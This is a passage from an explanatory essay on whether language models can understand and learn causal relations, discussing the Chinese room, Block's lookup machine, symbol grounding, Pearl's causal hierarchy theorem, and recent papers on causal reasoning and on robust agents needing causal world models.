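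Because Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect, the room would pass any test of causal reasoning. Someone could ask it in Chinese whether the man would have paid if the hamburger had been good, and it would answer as sensibly as a Chinese speaker. Searle's argument therefore gives no reason to expect an AI system to get such questions wrong.

### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), also imagines a machine that talks perfectly and understands nothing, but he draws a different lesson. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each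 further reply, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

Such a machine could pass any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it. He compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence.

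Nobody could build Block's lookup machine with ordinary matter. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that a conversation has 100 of them, which makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. His argument needs only a logically possible machine, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But the size of the list of conversations is a reason to doubt that a real language model works this way. Even a network with 10¹⁵ weights couldn't store more than a tiny fraction of the list, and real models also write replies that nobody thought of in advance. Block says that if a machine had general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, even though people built it.

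A sceptic could fall back on a less extreme possibility. Block suggests that a machine that only had to talk as well as most people do might combine a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If you told ELIZA "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father, simply because it had picked out the word "father". People who say that language models only match patterns often have something like this in mind, though with far better tricks. Calculations about storage don't rule it out. Only experiments could, and their results might change Block's mind about a system but wouldn't change Searle's.

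### Symbols and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad developed Searle's point into the symbol grounding problem. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts that he asked how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, not just meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition only leads to more words that the learner can't read.

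Harnad's solution requires direct experience for only a basic set of words. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he thought that the senses let us tell things apart and sort them into categories, which give these words their meaning. We can then build the meanings of other words from them. A child who has seen horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is without seeing one. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad argues that ChatGPT lacks this direct connection between words and things, which comes from sensing and acting.

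Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the best-known version of this argument about language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Bender and Koller argue that a system that sees only the form of language (marks, sounds or bytes) has no way to learn meaning, because it never sees the intents.

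Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied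 "You're not going to get away with this!"

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form, and therefore without meaning, would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. GPT-2 did fail, but current chatbots can easily suggest what to do about a bear, and Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science and programming. Perhaps Bender and Koller underestimated how much text reveals about the world. They say that the amount of text makes no difference, but the octopus overhears only two people, while a language model is trained on a great many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons.

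Another possibility is that current models have learned from more than form. Bender and Koller apply their argument only to systems trained purely to predict text, and accept that other data could teach some meaning. For example, they say a model trained on Java code without ever seeing what the programs do couldn't be expected to run one. Colleagues pointed out that published code includes tests pairing inputs with correct outputs, and Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to use those tests could conceivably learn what Java means. Developers now train many models to run programs and read the results, which is a much richer source of the same information. These models therefore have something like the contact that Bender and Koller thought was missing when they work with code, though they have less contact with physical objects such as coconuts.

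### Borrowed meaning, and cameras

Many philosophers think a speaker can use a word to refer to something they have never had contact with. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a theory in which someone first gives a thing its name and others pass the name on. A person who wrongly believes that Aristotle was a Roman general is still talking about Aristotle, because their use of the name goes back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, since it learned them from people whose words did.

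Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it isn't clear that language models intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several answers. One is that developers build models to continue people's patterns of use, which replaces the speaker's intention. Another is that simply repeating a name is enough to pass on its reference. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already given the text its meaning. On this view, models can't add to that meaning, but they can lose some of it when they make things up.

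Borrowed reference may be enough for a useful answer. Most people who talk about malaria parasites have never seen one either. But borrowed reference doesn't bring much understanding. The boy in Pritchard's example refers to faulty wiring when he repeats what the fire chief said, and a photocopy of the chief's report refers to it too.

The idea that meaning comes from a concept's role among other concepts is more helpful here. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill note that "perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine exists. On their view, it gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Understanding why malaria causes fever depends partly on such connections. The view has well-known problems. If every connection affects meaning, changing one belief could change the meaning of every word. Millière and Buckner also question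 whether statistical patterns amount to the inferences supposed to give concepts their meaning. Block's own version of the theory included links to perception and action, which a text-only model doesn't have in any straightforward sense.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that many of the most powerful models now process images, audio or even video as well as text. They also describe mistakes that experience of the world might have prevented. In a standard test of reasoning about beliefs, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to say what the person believes is inside. When a researcher made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, an older text-based model, often failed to realise that the person could see the popcorn. Other researchers found that many errors of this kind disappeared when they added a sentence spelling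 out what "transparent" implied. So the models could often reason about beliefs but had missed an obvious fact about seeing, which text was enough to supply.

Searle would say a camera just gives a computer more symbols. Bender and Koller think pictures could help a system learn meaning. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. They think this depends on whether training selected those states for getting facts about the world right, and they argue that training on people's ratings of answers can do this.

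### The feeling of understanding

In his later work, Searle made consciousness the main target of the Chinese room argument. Part of the argument's force seems to come from the man in the room having no feeling of understanding. Most of us know the feeling of suddenly grasping something, and one might think that a system without that feeling can't understand why anything happens.

The feeling of understanding certainly isn't sufficient for understanding. The self-proclaimed psychic who thinks he made someone trip may have it as strongly as a doctor who has found the right diagnosis. It probably isn't necessary either. An electrician who has traced a hundred faults may find the next one without any flash of insight, and we wouldn't say she understands it less than her apprentice, who is thrilled to have worked it out. Grimm's kind of grasping also doesn't require the feeling, because the evidence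 for it is the ability to answer what-if questions.

Even if understanding needs no special feeling, it could still require consciousness. Current language models would then probably not qualify. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, although one survey found that 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Some researchers think consciousness depends on living bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious but that today's models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. But if understanding requires consciousness, knowing that a model doesn't understand malaria wouldn't help a patient judge whether its advice is good.

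### Passing one test and failing the other

A worshipper in eighteenth-century Murcia was conscious, had stood in the rain, and knew what "rain" and "prayer" meant. He would meet Searle's, Harnad's, and Bender and Koller's requirements for understanding. But if he believed that the prayers brought the rain, he didn't understand why it rained. By contrast, the simple program that works out who would live or die in the firing squad example answers the causal questions correctly, though Searle would say that it understands nothing.

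So pointing out that an AI isn't conscious or has never touched anything doesn't show that it fails to grasp causes, and good answers to causal questions don't refute Searle. Contact with the world could still matter in practice, because an animal that can push things learns what happens when it pushes them. The octopus can only listen, though it might overhear A and B discussing what happened when they pushed something.

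## Can a system learn about causes from text alone?

Like the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, a language model training on text can only observe what people say. Pearl has long argued that no person or machine can learn causes from observational data, however plentiful, without starting from some assumptions about causes.

### One table, several explanations

Suppose a researcher has records of two variables, X and Y, each of which is always 0 or 1. Each is 1 half of the time, and they agree 80% of the time. In every 100 records there are then:

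| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 40 | 10 |
| X = 0 | 10 | 40 |

The researcher wants to know P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the chance that Y would be 1 if somebody set X to 1. The answer depends on what produced the table:

- If X causes Y and nothing influences both, setting X to 1 is as good as finding it at 1. The answer is 40/50 = 0.8.
- If Y causes X, setting X cuts the arrow from Y and leaves Y alone. The answer is 0.5.
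- If some third factor causes both, and X has no effect on Y, the answer is also 0.5.

A million more records would make the 80% figure more precise, but they wouldn't help us choose between these explanations. Mixed explanations, in which X affects Y and a confounder affects both, allow other answers too. In 50 of every 100 cases, X is already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and Y is 1 in 40 of them. In the other 50, X is 0, and the records can't show what Y would have been if X had been 1. Y might have been 1 in none of those cases or in all of them, so the probability that Y is 1 when X is set to 1 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

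The absence of a correlation can also mislead. Bareinboim and colleagues give equations for a treatment that works but looks useless in the records. To illustrate their equations, suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient. Two kinds always recover, one never does, and one recovers only with treatment. Doctors treat only the kind that never recovers and one of the kinds that always do. Half of the treated patients therefore recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. If the doctors treated everyone, three-quarters would recover, but the records don't show this because the patients whom the treatment would save never get it.

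### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that cases like these are the rule. Their theorem concerns the three levels of Pearl's ladder: observation (1), intervention (2) and counterfactuals (3). Write M ~ᵢ M′ when two causal models of the same variables agree on every statement at level i. If M* is the true model, level j "collapses" to a lower level i when, for every model M,

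M* ~ᵢ M implies M* ~ⱼ M.

If level 2 collapsed to level 1, for instance, any model that fitted all the observations would also correctly predict the effects of every intervention, and a researcher could infer causes from correlations. According to the theorem, the set of true models for which any such collapse happens has measure zero. This means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being in that set.

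Level 2 never collapses to level 1, because every causal model has a rival that fits the same observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. If the variables are correlated, a single hidden common cause can produce all the correlations in the rival. If they are uncorrelated, the rival can include an effect that never shows up in the observations, as in the treatment example.

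Similarly, experiments can't always answer level 3 questions. If half the treated patients and half the untreated patients in a large trial recover, the treatment may have no effect on anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The probability that a treated patient who died would have lived without treatment is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but no trial result could distinguish the two cases.

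The theorem applies to data without assumptions. Under fairly general assumptions, researchers have methods that recover parts of a causal graph from observations alone. In the fire chief's graph, faulty wiring and current both cause overheating. In records from many houses, wiring faults and current might be unrelated to each other, although each is related to overheating. If overheating caused either of them, the two would normally be related. So someone who assumes that no two influences cancel exactly can conclude that overheating causes neither, without assuming anything about wires in particular.

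Philosophers summarise the point with Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". It means that causal conclusions require some causal information as input, but that input doesn't have to include the particular causes inferred.

### What changes when the data are text

Tiehen applies this argument to language models. Learning to predict how a text will continue means learning associations. Truths about causes always go beyond truths about association, so a learner needs some causal assumptions that it did not get from its data. Nobody programs such assumptions into a standard language model before training. Tiehen concludes that these models can't learn or understand causal relations.

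Tiehen cites Mackenzie's 2023 interview with Pearl to show that Pearl extends his claim to language models. But in that interview Pearl said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof, because he had not taken into account that training text might contain causal information. When Mackenzie asked whether AI programs were still stuck on the lowest level of the ladder, Pearl said that this had changed, and that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", which may contain information from levels two and three.

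He was right to reconsider. The theorem applies to observing some variables and drawing conclusions about the causes of those same variables. It would apply fully to a model whose entire training text was a daily list of prayers and rainfall in Murcia. But real training text also includes historians' explanations that the prayers didn't bring the rain, and reports of experiments in which people changed one thing and watched another. A system that reads such a report observes only words, but those words describe an intervention on something other than the text. The theorem still rules out determining from the words alone what would have made their authors write something different, but critics of language models rarely worry about that.

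Tiehen notes that someone can learn words like "pain" from their causal roles only if they already grasp what "causes" means. One could reply in the same way to the historian's sentence, since a system that doesn't know what causing is gains nothing from reading that prayer doesn't cause rain. This is the strongest objection to relying on text, but it concerns how a system could come to have the concept of a cause, whereas the theorem concerns which causal model is true. Text also connects the word "cause" with recipes, warnings, repairs, excuses and experiments, and a system that learned all those connections might have learned the concept. Whether that would be enough depends on whether a concept's role among other concepts can give it meaning, which is disputed.

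Pearl said people also learn a great deal about causes from books, often from teachers who never ran an experiment. But he kept part of his criticism. He thinks that people are born with a causal template, which they update as they learn, and that ChatGPT had no structure to fit new knowledge into.

He was also only half satisfied with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it act and rewarding good results. He placed it at "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can learn from many games that one move beats another, but can infer nothing about a third move it hasn't tried. This overstates the limits of chess programs, which constantly evaluate positions they haven't encountered before. He objected more convincingly that knowing the effect of doing A and the effect of doing B may not be enough to know the effect of doing both. In the firing squad example,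 once the court has given the order, stopping either rifleman alone doesn't save the prisoner, but stopping both does. Nobody could learn this just by stopping one rifleman at a time.

*At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post about the interview, called Pearl's concession a "partial oops" and argued that a powerful enough learner should be able to overcome having only second-hand information. Pearl doesn't seem to have gone that far. According to a published summary of his January 2026 conversation with Harris, he still thinks that the ladder of causation sets mathematical limits on what language models can derive, and that more data and computing power won't remove them. A summary is weak evidence of his exact view, but this one is compatible with what he said in 2023, because a model could repeat causal statements from its training text without being able to derive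 new ones.

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) had noticed the same gap shortly before Pearl's interview appeared, and called it a "loop hole" in the theorem. They think the gap explains why language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly, and shows that the models don't really reason about causes.

A scientist could try to establish that air gets colder with altitude by pairing measurements of altitude and temperature from different cities and mountain ranges. A language model can get that conclusion from Wikipedia, which already states it.

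To make this precise, Zečević and colleagues define a causal model as "meta" with respect to another if observing the variables of the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. Countries that eat more chocolate, for instance, have won more Nobel prizes per head, presumably because rich countries do well on both counts. Now let W be a variable whose value is a whole causal graph, Chocolate ← Wealth → Prizes. Someone who merely observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes, and can conclude that

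P(Prizes | do(Chocolate)) = P(Prizes).

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Its answers would then reflect correlations between questions about causes and statements about causes. This would also explain its mistakes, because text contains false causal claims as well as true ones. For example, a model trained on the writings of Murcia's clergy might have learned that religious processions bring rain.

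Proving the conjecture would mean tracing each answer to the training text and showing that it was the best answer under the training objective. Zečević and colleagues consider this more or less infeasible, so they only measure how often models answer correctly. In one experiment, they told a model that A causes B, B causes C and so on, for up to ten letters, and asked whether an earlier letter causes a later one. GPT-3 got 9 of 20 such questions right. GPT-4 got all 20, but an earlier version of the questions was already online when OpenAI trained it.

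Another of their tests, which used invented words such as "Quab" and "Wahrg" in place of letters, is more informative. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. Six yes-or-no questions are not many, but nobody had already written down what quabs cause, so GPT-4 must have combined the statements in the question. This is evidence against the conjecture if it means that the particular fact must be in the training text. The conjecture may well be true if it means only that the training text contained similar reasoning about other things, but it would then also apply to most of what students learn from logic textbooks.

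Zečević and colleagues also suggest that learning from the measurements is arguably what we mean by understanding, and that reading the article doesn't provide this. But measurements of altitude and temperature don't settle which causes which either. The method they mention for inferring the direction assumes a linear relationship and noise with a certain kind of distribution. People who learned from a book that air cools with height also seem to understand why mountaintops are cold. By Grimm's standard, they have some understanding if they can work out, say, what would happen to a thermometer on a rising balloon.

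### Learning to experiment by watching

A text can also describe how somebody found a cause, and a learner could pick up the method. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to be a scientist by reading about past experiments. They first argue that it could. Suppose an expert always begins by setting every variable in turn and watching what changes. A learner can copy this routine on a new system without understanding that system. The results give it all the information it needs about the system's causes, so in principle it can use that information as the expert would.

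They then trained a neural network to imitate recordings of such an expert. Each recording involved a new causal graph of five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable and saw the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and set whichever variable would best achieve it. D never influenced E in the training recordings, even indirectly.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the network on graphs in which D was the best way to control E. The network ran the experiments, found the connection, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value of E or going by correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment only on those, even when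 it had never seen that combination of variables.

These results are consistent with Pearl, because the network trained passively on recordings full of interventions that somebody else had carried out. It also had to be able to intervene during the test, since observing the new graph was not enough. But the network used a causal link that was missing from its training data. This counts against an earlier prediction by Willig and others, which Lampinen and colleagues quote, that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess" from language models.

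Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained only to predict text. When its prompt included a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases. Explanations also helped in another experiment, which used simulated objects. The features that might have mattered were perfectly confounded in the training data, so it was impossible to tell from the data alone which one did. Networks that also learned from explanations in words could still generalise correctly. This is what we would expect if text can supply the causal assumptions that observations lack.

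### Does prediction resemble an experiment?

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that training on text is itself a way of finding causes. He starts from the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill and others described. If two situations differ in only one respect, and something happens in only one of them, then that respect made the difference. Scientists use this method when they change one condition of an experiment and keep the rest the same.

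According to Pietsch, language models do something similar with words. The preceding words are the circumstances and the next word is the phenomenon. In "The capital of France is", replacing "France" with "Spain" changes the next word, so the country is a difference-maker. Replacing "capital" with "capital city" doesn't change it, so that wording is irrelevant here. With text from enough different contexts, a model can learn which words matter to which others and in what combinations. Pietsch thinks this explains why models need so much text, and why they can write sensible sentences that occur nowhere in it. He also thinks Pearl's framework does little to explain how models learn, since they don't use Pearl's formal rules for reasoning about interventions.

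This is a good reason not to describe training as simply storing sentences, but it's less convincing as an account of how models learn about causes in the world. Scientists who apply the method of difference change one thing themselves, whereas nobody rewrites the training text one word at a time to see what follows. Even a perfect set of matching sentences would show only what makes a difference to the text. In the minutes of Murcia's council, for example, an entry about a procession might make a later entry about rain more likely, even among entries that were otherwise alike, although processions don't affect the weather.

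Pietsch allows for this by saying that the structure in text represents relationships in the world if the training texts are "adequately chosen". Texts that report experiments and argue about causes could meet this condition, but records that only list which events occurred together could not, for the reasons Pearl gave.

### A proof about similar texts

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue for a different kind of limit. They consider problems that list which variables correlate and which are independent, and ask whether some causal claim follows. Their theorem covers a system that gives each candidate answer a score by adding up fixed features of the text, each with a weight. For a right and a wrong answer whose texts, including the reasoning that leads to them, are almost the same, Roy and Parbhoo derive the limit

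score(right) − score(wrong) ≤ Bκ√(2δ).

Here B limits the overall size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how much the proportions of the features differ between the two texts. If B and κ are both 1, the scores can differ by at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and by at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as the number of variables grows, because the list of correlations gets much longer while the part that determines the answer stays a few words long. They conclude that neither further training on examples nor putting examples in the prompt can make language models of any size reliable at this task.

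The inequality isn't true in general. Two texts whose features are in the same proportions have a δ of 0, yet they can get different scores if one text's features are all larger. The inequality does hold when both texts' features have the same overall size, but the conclusion still relies on the assumption, which may be false, that language models train in the "lazy regime", where a network adjusts how it weighs its existing features without learning new ones. A network that learned a feature for the decisive detail could represent two nearly identical texts very differently. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that networks have to leave the lazy regime to learn new representations and that this might remove the obstacle. The inequality also isn't specific to causes, so it would apply just as well to two long contracts that differ by the word "not".

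The paper's main illustration, which compares a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, also has a problem. Correlations can't tell these graphs apart, because in both V₁ and V₃ are independent once V₂ is known, but the paper says they can. The task is to say what holds in every graph that fits the listed correlations, so both graphs must have the same answer, but the paper says they call for opposite ones.

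As a remedy, Roy and Parbhoo propose keeping the final decision outside the language model. The model first generates candidate graphs. A separate program then prompts it with questions such as whether V₃ would change if someone set V₁, and raises the probability of the graphs that match its answer. With an assumed error rate of 10%, each answer multiplies the odds of a matching graph against a non-matching one by nine.

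These questions are about interventions, but nobody carries one out. The variables are just letters, so the model has no outside knowledge of them. If the correlations are consistent with two graphs, the model's answers can't reveal which one is true. The guarantee that the procedure will find the true graph therefore depends on assuming that the model is right more than half of the time, and a sceptic would question that assumption.

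The procedure can still help by splitting a long deduction into short ones. On an existing test with up to six variables, the language model GLM-5.1 scored 34 out of 100 when Roy and Parbhoo asked it directly and 93 with the procedure. The model could apparently do much of the reasoning once the procedure organised it. Their results on larger graphs, with 7 to 24 variables, are harder to interpret because the correct answer to every test question is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100%. GLM-5.1 with the procedure scored roughly 85%, while a smaller model that they trained on such problems fell from 70% on the smallest graphs to 35% on the largest. They attribute this decline to the effect described by their theorem. However, the share of problems in their full dataset whose answer is yes rises from 16% to 46% as the graphs grow, so a model that had only learned to answer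 yes more often for larger graphs would decline in the same way.

### When observations crowd out interventions

Even if text can contain reports of interventions, a system still has to use them properly when it also has ordinary observations. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this with small language models of 25.7 million weights, trained from scratch on artificial worlds. In the 50 test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes high values of X go with low values of Y, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Each prompt contained a few records from a world and a question about what Y would be if someone set X to a certain value. Xun trained one model for each kind of prompt and counted the worlds in which each model got the direction of the effect right.

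| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The result in the first row is expected, because observations don't determine the answer when there is a hidden confounder. Training on more questions about interventions didn't help either while the prompts still contained only observations. As Xun raised the share of these questions from none to all, the models predicted larger effects but didn't get the direction right more often. The four wrong directions in the last row are about as many as random variation in the records would produce.

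The middle row is more worrying. Those prompts contained interventions that pointed the right way, but in 19 worlds the model followed the observations instead. Doubling the number of interventions in the prompt didn't fix this. When Xun deleted the observations, the same model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds without further training. It had evidently learned to use interventions, and the observations stopped it from doing so. The effect grew with the number of observations. Across 37 worlds, the model got 31 right with one observation in the prompt, 22 with two and 17 with four.

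X also raised Y in every training world, so a model could do well by always predicting an increase. Xun tested the two models from the lower rows of the table on textbook problems in which the effect could go either way. They got the direction right only about half the time, and nearly always predicted an increase. Xun then trained new models on worlds with effects in both directions. In such worlds, the model that saw only interventions recovered about three-quarters of the true effect on average, so it was inferring the direction from the evidence. The model that saw both kinds of record recovered essentially none of the effect. On the textbook problems, both models still tended to predict an increase.

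Xun repeated the original comparison with models of 0.93 billion weights. Observations still did harm. The model with mixed records got the direction wrong in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer, against 3 of 50 for the model with interventions only. But even with interventions only, the larger model was right in 14 worlds and predicted little or no effect in 33, so it was worse at the task than the small one. None of these models had been trained on ordinary language, and all were far smaller than the chatbots people use. If large models have the same weakness, a doctor who gave one both the results of a drug trial and the hospital's patient records might get a worse answer than if they had given it only the trial results.

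## Does coping with change require a causal model?

Pearl's argument and the experiments on small models concern what a system can learn from its data. Richens and Everitt (2024) instead asked what a system must have learned if it makes good decisions. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they proved that any agent that decides well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that chooses between options in pursuit of a goal, such as a doctor or a program that labels images. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent learned or how it works inside.

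### Why change makes causes matter

A distribution shift is a change between the conditions a system trained in and those it works in. The earlier records, in which X and Y agree 80% of the time, help show why causes matter under such a shift. A system that sees X and has to guess Y should guess the same value, and it will be right 80% of the time without knowing which causes which.

Now suppose that Y is whether a machine has a fault, and X is whether its warning light is on. Someone rewires the light so that it comes on exactly when it would previously have stayed off, and tells the system. The system should now guess the opposite of what it sees. Suppose instead that X is a switch, Y is a lamp, and someone reverses the position of every switch. The lamps respond to the new positions, so the system should go on guessing that X and Y are the same. The old records look identical in both cases,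 so a system that had learned only from them would have no basis for choosing the right response when told that someone had reversed X.

Richens and Everitt therefore say that learning to cope with such shifts implicitly involves causal discovery. If the training data and the system's built-in assumptions don't determine which variable causes the other, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every shift.

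### The three theorems

In the tasks that Richens and Everitt consider, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision. It then gets a score, called its utility, which depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent's policy is its rule for deciding. Its regret, δ, is how much average utility it loses by not following the best policy:

δ = (average utility of the best policy) − (average utility of the agent's policy)

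The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing the value, adding 2 to it, and reversing a yes-or-no variable. (A rule such as "make X match Y" could create a loop if X causes Y, so using it would require knowing the graph first.) The shifts also include mixtures of these, such as curing a disease in a random 70% of patients.

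The theorems cover tasks that meet two conditions. The best policy must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore every shift. The decision also must not change anything else that affects the utility. Forecasting rain meets the second condition, but seeding clouds doesn't because it can change whether it rains.

1. If an agent has a best policy for every mixture of local interventions, those policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility.
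2. If its regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate model. Each probability in the model is off by at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly with δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may leave out weak causal links.
3. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy for every such shift. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the resulting regret grows linearly with the error.

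The first two theorems hold for almost all tasks, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. An exception would be a task with a variable that affects how widely an outcome varies but never the average utility of any decision.

### Reading a causal graph off a doctor's choices

Richens and Everitt explain their proof with two hidden variables, X and Y, which could be two diseases that nobody can observe directly. The numbers below are invented.

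A doctor decides whether to give a painkiller to a ward's patients, who may each have one, both or neither of two diseases. The painkiller gives 2 points of relief for each disease a patient has, and its side effects take away 1 point. Its net benefit is therefore −1 for a patient with neither disease, 1 for a patient with one, and 3 for a patient with both. The doctor always makes the best choice for the ward as a whole. An observer knows these values and sees what the doctor prescribes, but doesn't know how common the diseases are or whether either causes the other.

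First, someone cures X in every patient, and the doctor stops prescribing. The painkiller's average value, *v*, must now be below zero. To find out how far below, the observer imagines mixing these patients with others who have been given Y but not X, for whom the painkiller is worth 1. If a fraction *q* of the patients come from the first group, the painkiller is worth *qv* + (1 − *q*) on average. The doctor prescribes it when *q* is small and stops when *q* passes 2/3. At that point both choices must be equally good, so

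(2/3)*v* + 1/3 = 0, which gives *v* = −1/2.

Once X is cured, the painkiller's average value is twice the chance of having Y, minus 1. That chance must therefore be 1/4. The observer does the same for three other interventions:

| Intervention on the first group | Patients mixed in | Doctor switches at | Implied chance of the other disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove X | Y only | *q* = 2/3 | Y: 1/4 |
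| Give everyone X | Neither disease | *q* = 1/3 | Y: 1/2 |
| Remove Y | X only | *q* = 2/3 | X: 1/4 |
| Give everyone Y | Neither disease | *q* = 2/5 | X: 1/4 |

Giving people X makes Y more common, but giving people Y doesn't change how common X is, so the graph is X → Y. The observer also knows how common each combination of the diseases is. For instance, 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of patients originally had both.

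An imperfect doctor might switch at a slightly different point. If the doctor's regret can be up to 0.1 points, the switch in the first row could come between *q* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.73, and the observer's estimate of the chance of Y could be from 0.17 to 0.32. If the limit is 0.05 points, the estimate could be from 0.21 to 0.29. Halving the limit roughly halves the error, as the second theorem implies. But if giving people X had raised the chance of Y only from 0.25 to 0.27, the observer might have missed the link.

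For larger graphs, the proof first identifies the causes of the variables that directly affect the utility, then the causes of those causes. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. Even when they allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in utility between the two decisions, their method found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

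### Goals that take many steps

The doctor makes a single decision in each of many environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. The paper defines a world model as the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

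Suppose an agent can handle any goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals, and that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. (Here δ measures regret as a proportion.) Its choices then determine each *P* to within

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 1,000 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.02. Even if δ is 0.9, which means the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.07. So an agent needs an accurate model to be even modestly successful at very long tasks.

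The method again looks for the point where the agent changes its choice. For example, before a robot tries a sticky door 100 times, one could ask it to press one button to bet that the door will open at most *k* times, or another to bet that it will open more often. If the robot switches buttons when *k* is around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. An agent choosing between two levers only needs to know which is more likely to open the door, not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The doctor also looks only one step ahead, but needs a causal model because the environment keeps changing.

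Coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose pressing a button always sets off a light and a buzzer within the same step. An agent can use the button for any goal without knowing whether the light triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the light. If someone removed the bulb, the agent would need to know which triggers which.

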